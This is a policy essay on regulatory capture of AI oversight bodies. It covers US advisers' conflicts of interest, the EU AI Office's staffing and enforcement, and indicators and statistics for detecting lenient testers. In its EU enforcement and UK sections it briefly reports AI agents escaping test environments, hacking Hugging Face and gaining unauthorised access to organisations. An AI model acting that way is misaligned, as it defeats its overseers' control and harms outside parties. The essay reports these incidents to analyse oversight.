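Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the June order followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Officials said Anthropic had known of the problem and released Fable anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Axios does not report that Amazon had a commercial motive, and a security complaint from a competitor or business partner can be correct.

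The order effectively created a licensing system for one company's models, weeks after the administration promised that its testing framework would not become one. Krishnan and Sacks had argued for leaving AI companies alone, so the order is hard to explain as a success for them. The order doesn't rule out capture either, since a measure that hurts one lab may help its rivals, as in Stigler's theory.

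Anthropic's competitors sometimes got easier treatment. Kahn reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from widening access to Mythos on security grounds but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. But Mythos was the stronger model, and Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, so officials may have had reasons other than favouring OpenAI.

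The Pentagon also had an official with a personal stake in a rival of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees its negotiations with AI companies, sold shares in xAI in 2026 for a profit of up to $24 million, according to a Guardian report relayed by Raw Story's *Trump official in legal hot water after murky $24 million stock sale*. xAI had an agreement with the Pentagon. The sale shows that Michael had a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict affected how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed openly about surveillance and weapons, which would be enough to explain the break.

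### One part of the industry or all of it?

These events suggest influence by one part of the industry more than influence by all of it. The state-law order had broad industry support, but the chip decisions mainly helped chipmakers and their foreign customers. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed with OpenAI and Anthropic about testing.

Sacks's investments suggest why his interests might differ from those of the labs. Most of the companies he kept stakes in make software or hardware, and many of them probably buy access to AI models, so they would benefit from cheap models and competition among developers. Some Chinese models cost about 18 cents per million tokens (small pieces of text), while comparable American ones cost roughly $4, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. In July 2026, as officials debated whether to restrict Chinese models, Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic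 a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition.

He may simply have believed this, since he had praised open-source models and competition among several developers a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). His holdings also don't fully explain his alliance with Musk and Zuckerberg, because he had moved to sell his stakes in xAI and Meta. He and Musk had known each other since PayPal, so friendship and a shared outlook may have mattered as much as money. In the terms used earlier, that would be cultural rather than material influence.

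A theory of capture by one part of an industry can become too easy to prove, because almost every decision pleases some company. A critic should therefore name the group first, then examine cases where it disagrees with other companies. If the group is Sacks, his fellow investors, Meta and xAI, the cancelled ceremony in May supports the theory, but the order Trump signed in June supports it only partly. Krishnan also helped broker the agreements that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. An adviser who wanted only to keep officials away from the industry would have been unlikely to do that.

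The phone calls in May are the best evidence of influence here. Officials had negotiated the text for weeks, and the president dropped it within hours of hearing from three men from the industry. Calling this capture also requires showing that the shorter testing period harmed the public, and nobody has yet shown that 30 days is too few. Harm is also hard to show for the chip decisions, because people who want to slow China's progress disagree about whether selling it chips helps or hurts that goal.

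### Why policy advisers and testers carry different risks

Presidents choose policy advisers such as Sacks partly for their opinions, and his job did not require him to find flaws in models. A testing body hires people to find out things it does not know. The argument that government needs industry's technical knowledge therefore supports hiring a researcher who can break a safeguard much more than hiring an investor to decide whether safeguards should be compulsory. Investors know how start-ups raise money and what rules cost them, but a government can ask investors about this without giving them a post.

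Mistakes are also harder to demonstrate in policy advice than in testing. If a tester reports that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, another team can repeat the experiment. Later in 2026, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. No single experiment could settle that judgment about risk. But advisers like Sacks argue their case on podcasts and television, so critics can answer them, while a tester's decision to leave out an experiment may never become public.

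Recusal can also be harder for an adviser on national AI policy than for a tester. A tester with shares in one lab can sell them or leave that lab's models to a colleague. The adviser's work affects nearly every AI company, so if he owns stakes in hundreds of them, he can't recuse himself from decisions about them and still do his job.

The Sacks case is poor evidence that a former OpenAI researcher would be lenient at a testing body. Sacks had not worked at a lab, he kept his private job and many of his investments, and his work was to argue for policies. Likewise, the skill of the testers who found flaws in ChatGPT Agent does not show whether an investor's advice on chip exports is sound. Evidence about one job applies to the other only where both involve the same mechanism, such as owning shares in a company that the work affects.

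Policy advice and testing can still affect each other. Krishnan joined the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the US AI Safety Institute sent no one, according to the Revolving Door Project. By 2026 Kratsios was helping manage the institute's successor. If a policy adviser can decide which test results the public sees, his interests matter for testing even if every tester is neutral.

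## How does the European AI Office compare?

The European AI Office can order a company to answer its questions, which neither the British nor the American testing body can do. One argument for hiring lab alumni is that they know what to request and can get it informally, so a regulator that can compel answers might need them less. The Office has had this power for only a few months, but its hiring and first requests provide some evidence on whether this is so.

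### Powers since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which it uses through the Office, took effect on August 2, 2026. According to McNeil's (2026) Associated Press report, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

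A later amendment, known as the omnibus, did not delay these powers, but it did postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that filters job applications. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). However, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

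### Who works at the Office?

The Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had only 36 people. Days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

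Many of the new posts are temporary. Forkast describes a drive to recruit 40 contract agents, including technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals, which would bring the total to about 165. Unlike permanent officials, contract agents usually work for the EU for a limited time. Some of these specialists will therefore have to look for other work after a few years, and AI companies are obvious employers for them.

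Pay is a bigger obstacle in Brussels than in London. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The Office can normally hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance their nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025.

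The safety unit had no head for its first year and a half. In December 2025 the post went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and during the search Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to choose one of its own officials, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The job eventually went to an academic, whose appointment the University of Oxford announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* around the time enforcement began.

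The Office's two most important technical posts therefore went to a policy official and a professor, whereas in Britain lab alumni have held several of the top scientific posts. Two appointments don't show how many lab alumni the Office employs, and no one seems to have published a count of its staff by previous employer. A "technical background" could mean experience at Google DeepMind or at a national cybersecurity agency. Transformer names three early recruits to the safety unit: Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. The Office thus recruits from industry, academia and other governments, but these three examples don't show in what proportions.

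### Independence rules for the scientific panel

The Office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. They advise on testing methods and on which models pose systemic risks (risks that could affect the EU as a whole). A majority of the panel can send the Office a formal alert about such a risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in academia, and the rest work in public bodies, independent research or civil society.

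The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one during their term. It also requires the Commission to publish their declarations of interest. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applied the same ban from the moment a candidate applied. In the call, the Commission asked candidates to declare jobs and consulting work from the past five years, research funding, relatives' interests, and investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work. If a candidate declares an interest, the Commission can reject the candidate, exclude him or her from certain discussions and votes, or decide that there is no conflict.

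These rules exclude current lab employees but not former ones. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both on the panel, used to work at OpenAI, and another member, Karl Tuyls, used to work at Google DeepMind. A researcher could apply the day after leaving a lab, provided she declared the job. The rules also don't require members to sell shares in a former employer, though the Commission may restrict what they work on. The EU can therefore use lab experience while letting the public see where it comes from, which Britain's institute doesn't do for its ordinary researchers. However, disclosure doesn't change any assumptions that members bring from the labs about which risks matter.

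The panel cannot question a company directly. A member the Commission has put in charge of a task can propose an information request if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports it. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. So if officials were lenient towards a company, the panel could only press them to act.

### Paying outsiders to build the tests

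The Office buys much of its testing expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six parts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and social harms. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors would develop risk scenarios and thresholds with the Office and build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use.

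Most of the known contract winners are not AI developers. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its partners, SecureBio, had already won a contract from the American testing center (SecureBio, 2026). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research nonprofit Epoch AI won work on loss of control. The consultancy Technopolis Group is developing evaluations of social harms.

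Contracting gives the Office access to specialists it could never hire on its pay scale. It also gives the Commission a say in the thresholds, which many governments have borrowed from the labs. But the contractors have interests too. METR, a nonprofit that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, needs the labs' cooperation for its own research and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of the panel's members also work for contractors. Adam Gleave, for example, runs FAR.AI. The ban on contracts with AI providers does not cover FAR.AI, which is not a provider, so the Commission has to keep panel members from judging their own organisations' work.

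The Office may also come to depend on its contractors for its knowledge. An official who can't tell a good test from a bad one will have to accept the contractor's word, much as she would otherwise have accepted the company's. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so she may have trouble finding a second opinion.

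### Did companies have too much say in the Code of Practice?

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer.

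Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, led the drafting of the code in four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission missed its May 2 deadline (Euronews, 2025) and published the final code in July.

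Companies that develop models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and that civil society had far fewer opportunities to influence the text. When the Commission announced the process, it had justified the workshops by saying the code was important to the companies that would have to apply it, and promised to share minutes with the other participants.

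The Commission's reason is fair, since developers know best whether a proposed test can be done. But the other participants only learn what a company said by reading the minutes, so they can't challenge it in the room. The chairs could have invited a few independent testers to the same workshops.

One change between drafts of the code fits the complaint. The second draft required developers of the most capable models to always assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. The final code requires them to always assess only four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

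The change helped companies, but that does not show that they caused it. The chairs may have thought that discrimination did not fit well with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which focuses on the abilities of the most capable models. Some chairs who did not work for a lab were also known for their concern about catastrophic risks. The Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk and is paying Technopolis to develop tests for social harms.

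Four of the chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, now sit on the scientific panel. They know what the code was meant to achieve but may be slower than newcomers to notice what it leaves out. Technopolis also helped the Office prepare the code before winning its contract. Shared assumptions can therefore persist in a small group of independent experts as well as among people from industry.

### The first enforcement steps

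The Office spent its first year of supervising these models in talks with companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, calls its approach in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

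Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. They covered safety, security and copyright. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published the required summaries of their training data.

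The Office faced a harder test that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on September 11 a Commission spokesman told both companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model.

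In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The Office sent them after it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to report every time a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

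The Act may not cover these incidents, however. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the law generally exempts testing before a model's release, which makes it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach is covered. Better staff could not remove that exemption, though they might find a duty that still applies, such as managing risks from a model already on the market.

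By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of a model, an order to correct one or a fine under these powers. This is weak evidence of leniency, because four months is a short time to gather evidence that will stand up in court, but it isn't evidence of rigour either. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, though the pace could be due to the safety unit's small size as easily as to reluctance to confront companies. The Office's refusal to settle for the companies' voluntary documents is a better sign of rigour. Its response to any incomplete answers will reveal more, because officials can ignore an incomplete answer without consequences, while punishing one could start a long legal fight.

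The clearest dispute about industry ties in Brussels is over the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI, a post outside the Office. Four civil society organisations complained about the choice, and the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists a case on the alleged conflict of interest. Like the White House advisers, the envoy works on policy rather than testing, so the case has little bearing on how the Office treats the labs.

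### Do legal powers reduce the need for insiders?

The Office's legal powers make it less dependent on former lab employees for information. If it can demand the records, interview the engineers and hear from whistleblowers, it doesn't need an employee with a friend at OpenAI to learn about an escaped agent. It also has less reason to be tactful, because a company can't lawfully end the relationship by refusing to cooperate.

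But the usefulness of a company's answer depends on what officials ask. They needed no inside knowledge to ask about the summer's incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed them. If officials request a list of every breach of containment, the company can still decide what counts as one, and a lab veteran might know that engineers record some breaches under another name. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is not enough while companies largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of such choices that companies would have to explain, which could mean officials don't need to know about them in advance.

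The Commission's power to order corrections makes expertise more necessary. A British tester who thinks a safeguard is inadequate only has to persuade a company or a minister. If the Commission restricts a model, it may have to defend the decision in the EU's courts against the engineers who built the model. It therefore needs people who can judge whether a cheaper fix would have worked, and lab experience seems hardest to replace for that task.

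Enforcement also creates more work. The Office has about 40 people in its safety unit and has sent requests to more than 30 companies, which leaves little more than one safety specialist per company. Most of those specialists could come from universities, nonprofits or cybersecurity agencies. Legal powers probably increase the need for technical staff but leave lab alumni a smaller, more important role in choosing what to demand and judging which corrections are feasible. An official in that role could also help a former employer most, by leaving out a question or accepting an inflated estimate of what a fix would cost.

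## How can one tell that an AI oversight body has been captured?

The public record does not show whether the British and American testing bodies have been lenient, mainly because both keep most of their results private. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture helps identify the missing evidence. It requires a critic to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused much of that shift.

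Hardly any accusation passes all three parts. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until the government abolished it, comes closest among American cases. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the airlines' own role is hard to pin down. A few years of mostly confidential AI tests are unlikely to provide better proof.

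### Why a friendly decision or an industry CV is not enough

A decision that benefits an industry does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that because almost any regulation makes somebody richer, people who look for winners are virtually certain to find some. They add that a decision may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public happen to want the same thing. For example, when the US center told OpenAI privately about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the secrecy suited OpenAI, but it also protected users until the company had fixed the flaws.

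An official's industry background shows that industry could have influenced policy, but not that it did. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police should question the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument. They apply the same reasoning to a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They write that capture is plausible in that case but far from proven.

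For AI, it is difficult to say what the public interest required. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some people also named innovation or competitiveness, which can conflict with that goal.

In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging capture against the intent of the relevant law. That could work for the European AI Office, but no statute defines the job of the British or American body. A critic could instead use the mandate that ministers gave them. But the US center's mandate includes promoting American AI, so publishing only the weaknesses of Chinese models might count as a success by that standard. Wei and colleagues take a different view. Their list of possible outcomes of capture includes an agency achieving only one of its two mandates.

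A narrower benchmark would be easier to use. For example, a critic could say that a testing body should tell ministers about every serious flaw that remains when a company releases a model. People can disagree with that standard, but an auditor with access to the files could check whether the body met it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases of capture, because they think false accusations are far more common. That high standard makes sense for concluding that a body has been captured, but a parliamentary committee needs much less evidence to ask for a testing body's drafts.

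### Ten indicators

Carpenter's essay complains that nobody has agreed on the warning signs of capture. For an AI testing body, these ten are reasonable candidates:

| Indicator | Data that exist | What would be suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings published | Public reports, which the bodies select themselves | Serious findings stay private even after a fix | The details would still help attackers |
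| Time from finding to publication | Dates for a few cases | Bad news takes longer to appear than good news | The company needed time to fix the flaw |
| Edits requested by companies | Hardly any from governments; some from outside testers | Conclusions become milder after a company's review | The company corrected a mistake or protected a trade secret |
| Releases delayed | No known public case | Testers advise a delay, then drop the advice when the company objects | The company produced new evidence or a quick fix |
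| Recusals | No public count for testers | Nobody withdraws from tests of a former employer | Managers give those tests to other people from the start |
| Shares held | Disclosures by some senior US officials and the EU's scientific panel | Testers own shares in companies they test | The shares are in a broad fund that the tester doesn't control |
| Where staff came from | Leaders' biographies and partial British hiring data | Most people who choose the tests came from one lab | Few other candidates had the skills |
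| Where staff went | Press reports and online CVs | Testers join companies whose results they softened | Labs hire the best testers |
| Meetings by type of organisation | Partial records, usually for senior officials only | Companies get many private meetings and their critics almost none | Testers have to discuss a model with its developer |
| Treatment of rival companies | Named reports on a few models | Similar flaws lead to different wording or advice | One company gave more access, or its flaw was easier to exploit |

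Half of these signs concern an oversight body's people and half concern their work. A body could do well on one half and badly on the other. For example, it could have no former AI lab employees but let companies rewrite its conclusions, and a review of its staff list would miss this.

The indicators are also better at detecting financial conflicts than habits of thought. A count of staff from each lab is only a rough guide to what those people believe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on outside bodies that would check AI systems, argues that disclosure and recusal can manage evaluators' financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify.

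Britain provides some evidence on how openly and quickly an oversight body reports its findings. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) says the institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Two years later the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was more open. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed AI agents acting outside a test on July 28, and names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber Daily dates the report's publication to August 4, a week later.

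A week is quick, but the accident happened in the institute's own test and had already affected outsiders, so it would have been hard to keep quiet. We can't tell from the dates how long the institute waits before publishing a flaw in a company's safeguards. A better check would be to compare how long it waits to publish after each company fixes its flaw.

For edits, the best example comes from outside government. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR wrote that this review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

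A government tester could publish the same kind of note with each report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control. The report would indicate whether any redaction was material to its conclusions, so readers would at least know when something important was missing.

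Delayed releases are a poor indicator of capture for a body that can't order a delay. The AI Safety Institute (2024) stated early on that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions and did not aim to declare any system "safe". Such a body might test rigorously and never delay a release. The number of changes it requested and the number that companies made would be more informative.

### What a count of published findings can hide

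Suppose a testing body publishes two adverse findings in a year. Three very different bodies could produce that number:

| Type of body | Serious flaws found | Fixed before release | Unfixed and unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Unskilled | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lenient | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The rigorous body got companies to fix 90 percent of the flaws it found, and told the public about the rest. The lenient body found just as many but let companies release models with 18 flaws that nobody else knew about. An outsider who sees only the last column can't tell the two bodies apart. A rigorous body's published total might even fall over time, as companies learn to fix problems sooner.

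Something like the first row may have happened in Britain in 2025. OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over one summer. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how the company enforced its policies or to further training of its filters. OpenAI does not say how many problems remained when it released its models. AISI published a short post about the work and referred readers to the companies' websites for details, so the public learned the number of reports from the company being tested.

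British ministers intend much of this work to happen in private. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how the institute uses its findings in daily dealings with companies, to strengthen their safeguards and inform their deployment decisions. If that works well, few findings will reach the public as bad news about a particular product.

To tell the three bodies apart, outsiders would need the whole row, with the flaws sorted by seriousness. They would also need "fixed" to mean that the testers had repeated the attack and it had failed. Otherwise, the lenient body could report 18 fixes that a company had only promised.

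### How many tests would it take to find a bias?

A more direct approach is to compare testers with different backgrounds. Suppose lab alumni lead 20 tests and report a serious problem in 6 of them (30 percent), while other staff lead 20 tests and report one in 10 (50 percent). This looks like leniency, but chance could easily explain it. The usual calculation divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of this size:

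*z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.3*

The 0.40 is the overall rate, 16 problems in 40 tests. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96. With a *z* of 1.3, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in five even if both groups were equally strict. The data are consistent with lab alumni reporting problems anywhere from 50 percentage points less often to about 10 points more often.

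This result would not clear the lab alumni either. If the true rates really were 30 and 50 percent, a comparison of 20 tests with 20 would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, each group would need

*n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50))² / 0.20² ≈ 93*

tests, or 186 in total. The 0.84 in the formula corresponds to the 80 percent chance. A subtler bias would need far more data. If the true rates were 40 and 50 percent, each group would need nearly 390 tests.

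Testing bodies don't have numbers like these. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the US center's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two and a half years after its creation. At that pace the center would need about a decade to reach 186, and by then the models and the testers would have changed. Counting every experiment separately would raise the total, but experiments by one team on one model are not independent judgments about companies.

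Even with more tests, managers might give lab alumni the models they know best, and those models might be safer. Lab alumni might also report fewer problems because they recognise false alarms that other testers mistake for real problems.

A testing body could get a better answer by having one lab alumnus and one other tester examine each model without seeing each other's results. Differences between models would then no longer distort the comparison. Suppose that only the other tester reported a problem in 22 percent of models, only the lab alumnus did in 2 percent, and they agreed on the rest. About 45 models would be enough to detect that difference. Another team could repeat the disputed experiments to find out who was right. Using two testers would double the work on each model, which would be hard for a small body with a few weeks before a release.

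A few documents might be better evidence than these statistics. Suppose an auditor found a draft that called a safeguard inadequate, an email from the company asking for a softer word, and a final report that used the softer word with no new evidence. These would show the change and the company's part in it. Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated pattern, so one such case would not prove capture, but it would be a good reason to read more drafts.

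### Why secrecy proves so little

A quiet testing body might be hiding leniency, or it might be getting flaws fixed before anyone can exploit them. Silence is evidence of capture only if a captured body is more likely to be silent than a rigorous one. Probability theory expresses this as

*odds of capture afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if captured / chance of the evidence if rigorous)*

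To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a body is captured, and then learns that it publishes very little. If 80 percent of captured bodies and 60 percent of rigorous ones publish very little, she should raise her estimate only slightly, to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3).

Now suppose she learns that testers removed a serious, unfixed flaw from a report because a company asked them to. If that happens at 20 percent of captured bodies but only 1 percent of rigorous ones, the odds of capture rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or a probability of about 83 percent. The innocent explanations in the table matter because the more easily a rigorous body could produce the same reading, the weaker that reading is as evidence of capture.

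People can therefore misread an oversight body's silence in two ways. Critics who treat it as evidence of capture will accuse rigorous bodies that work in private, and a government might respond by dismissing testers it can't replace. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture made while rules are still being debated can be premature and counterproductive. But if defenders always assume that silence is discretion, they will never notice a captured body, and the public will go on trusting models that nobody has properly examined.

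Carpenter's essay suggests measuring agencies against a capture "index", partly because officials tend to respond when others review their decisions against clear criteria. For AI testing, a single score could mislead. One new security rule could reduce the number of published findings, lengthen delays and make it impossible to compare companies. An index would count these as three warning signs, even though they share one cause, which may be a good one. Officials might also improve their score by publishing trivial findings. Separate figures, each with the body's explanation, would be more useful.

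### What could these bodies publish now?

A testing body could publish much of the table without helping anyone get past a safeguard. It could report how many of its technical staff came from frontier labs, universities, nonprofits and other parts of government, and where those who left went. It could also report the number of recusals, how many staff hold shares in AI companies, how many meetings it held with each type of organisation, and how many edits companies requested and how many it accepted. In a small team, the number of recusals might identify one person, but a total for the whole body usually would not.

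An oversight body could also describe each company's role in its tests. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Government testers could add how long they had to test and whether the company refused any of their requests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A public count of these findings would show how often poor access had prevented a proper test.

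Findings about flaws need more care. Combined totals for all companies, published after six months, would reveal little to an attacker but would also hide favouritism. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) relays the British institute's finding that the level of protection varied between companies. Checking whether the testers had been equally strict with each company would require separate figures for each. Publishing those before the flaws are fixed could show attackers which model to choose, so the figures should go first to an auditor or a parliamentary committee that can keep them confidential.

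The body could collect most of the other figures itself, but somebody else should check them because it has an interest in looking good. In Britain, the Civil Service Commission does part of this for hiring. Its *Exceptions* explains that it publishes the senior appointments it allows without open competition and audits those that departments approve themselves. In December 2025, it asked every organisation it regulates about improvements to that process, and all of them replied. It could presumably also ask the AI Security Institute for recruits' previous employers.

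It is harder to find someone who can apply these tests. Carpenter, writing about capture in general, considers several possible investigators. American inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, have the powers to trace industry influence, but he worries that they are already too busy. He thinks courts are badly suited to the task. Universities have researchers who could do it, but universities increasingly depend on money from governments and companies.

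An auditor checking for capture should read the test plans, drafts and company correspondence for a random sample of tests, including some tests of companies where staff members used to work. An auditor without technical training could see that a sentence had become milder between drafts, but would need help from someone who knows how labs test their models to notice that an important experiment was missing. That person may well have worked at a lab.

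## Can governments build AI expertise without hiring from AI companies?

Expertise in advanced AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) noted, but only a few oversight tasks depend on experience of training the largest models. Governments could therefore find people for much of the work elsewhere. They have six main alternatives:

| Source | Tasks it can cover | Time before it helps | Cost |
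|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, hired or on loan | Designing experiments, checking safety reports | Weeks to months | Roughly a university salary |
| Intelligence and national-laboratory staff | Judging dangerous answers about weapons or hacking, classified tests | Weeks if they already have clearance | A public salary, and a gap in another agency |
| Graduates trained in-house | Running established tests, later leading them | Months for simple work, about two years for full independence | Junior salaries and senior staff's teaching time |
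| Independent evaluators on contract | Building tests, giving second opinions | Most of a year, including the tender | About €2 million per type of risk in the EU |
| Standing expert panels | Reviewing methods, warning of neglected risks | Months | Low; Britain paid £720,000 for help with one international report |
| Public grants and computing | Inventing test methods, studying open-weight models | Often years | Whatever the government chooses to spend |

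The times in the table are rough estimates, except where an example below supports them. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that building the capacity to govern very powerful AI takes years, so governments can't wait until such systems exist. Governments therefore need to fund the slower sources of expertise well before anyone can show that they were necessary.

### Five ways to learn from outsiders

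Governments can also learn from people they don't employ. Von Knebel compares five ways of doing so:

| Method | What regulators gain | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) | Early, hands-on experience of new products | Expensive, and participants may get special treatment | Britain's financial regulator, since 2016 |
| Secondments | Expertise inside the regulator | The revolving door, especially when stays are short | Canada's plan to bring 50 outside leaders into public service |
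| Advisory councils | Advice from several disciplines, quickly and cheaply | Industry may dominate, or officials may ignore the advice | The EU's expert group on AI ethics |
| Public consultations | Practical information from many groups | Organisations with money and technical staff write the best submissions | Two Peruvian regulators that explain why they accepted or rejected each comment |
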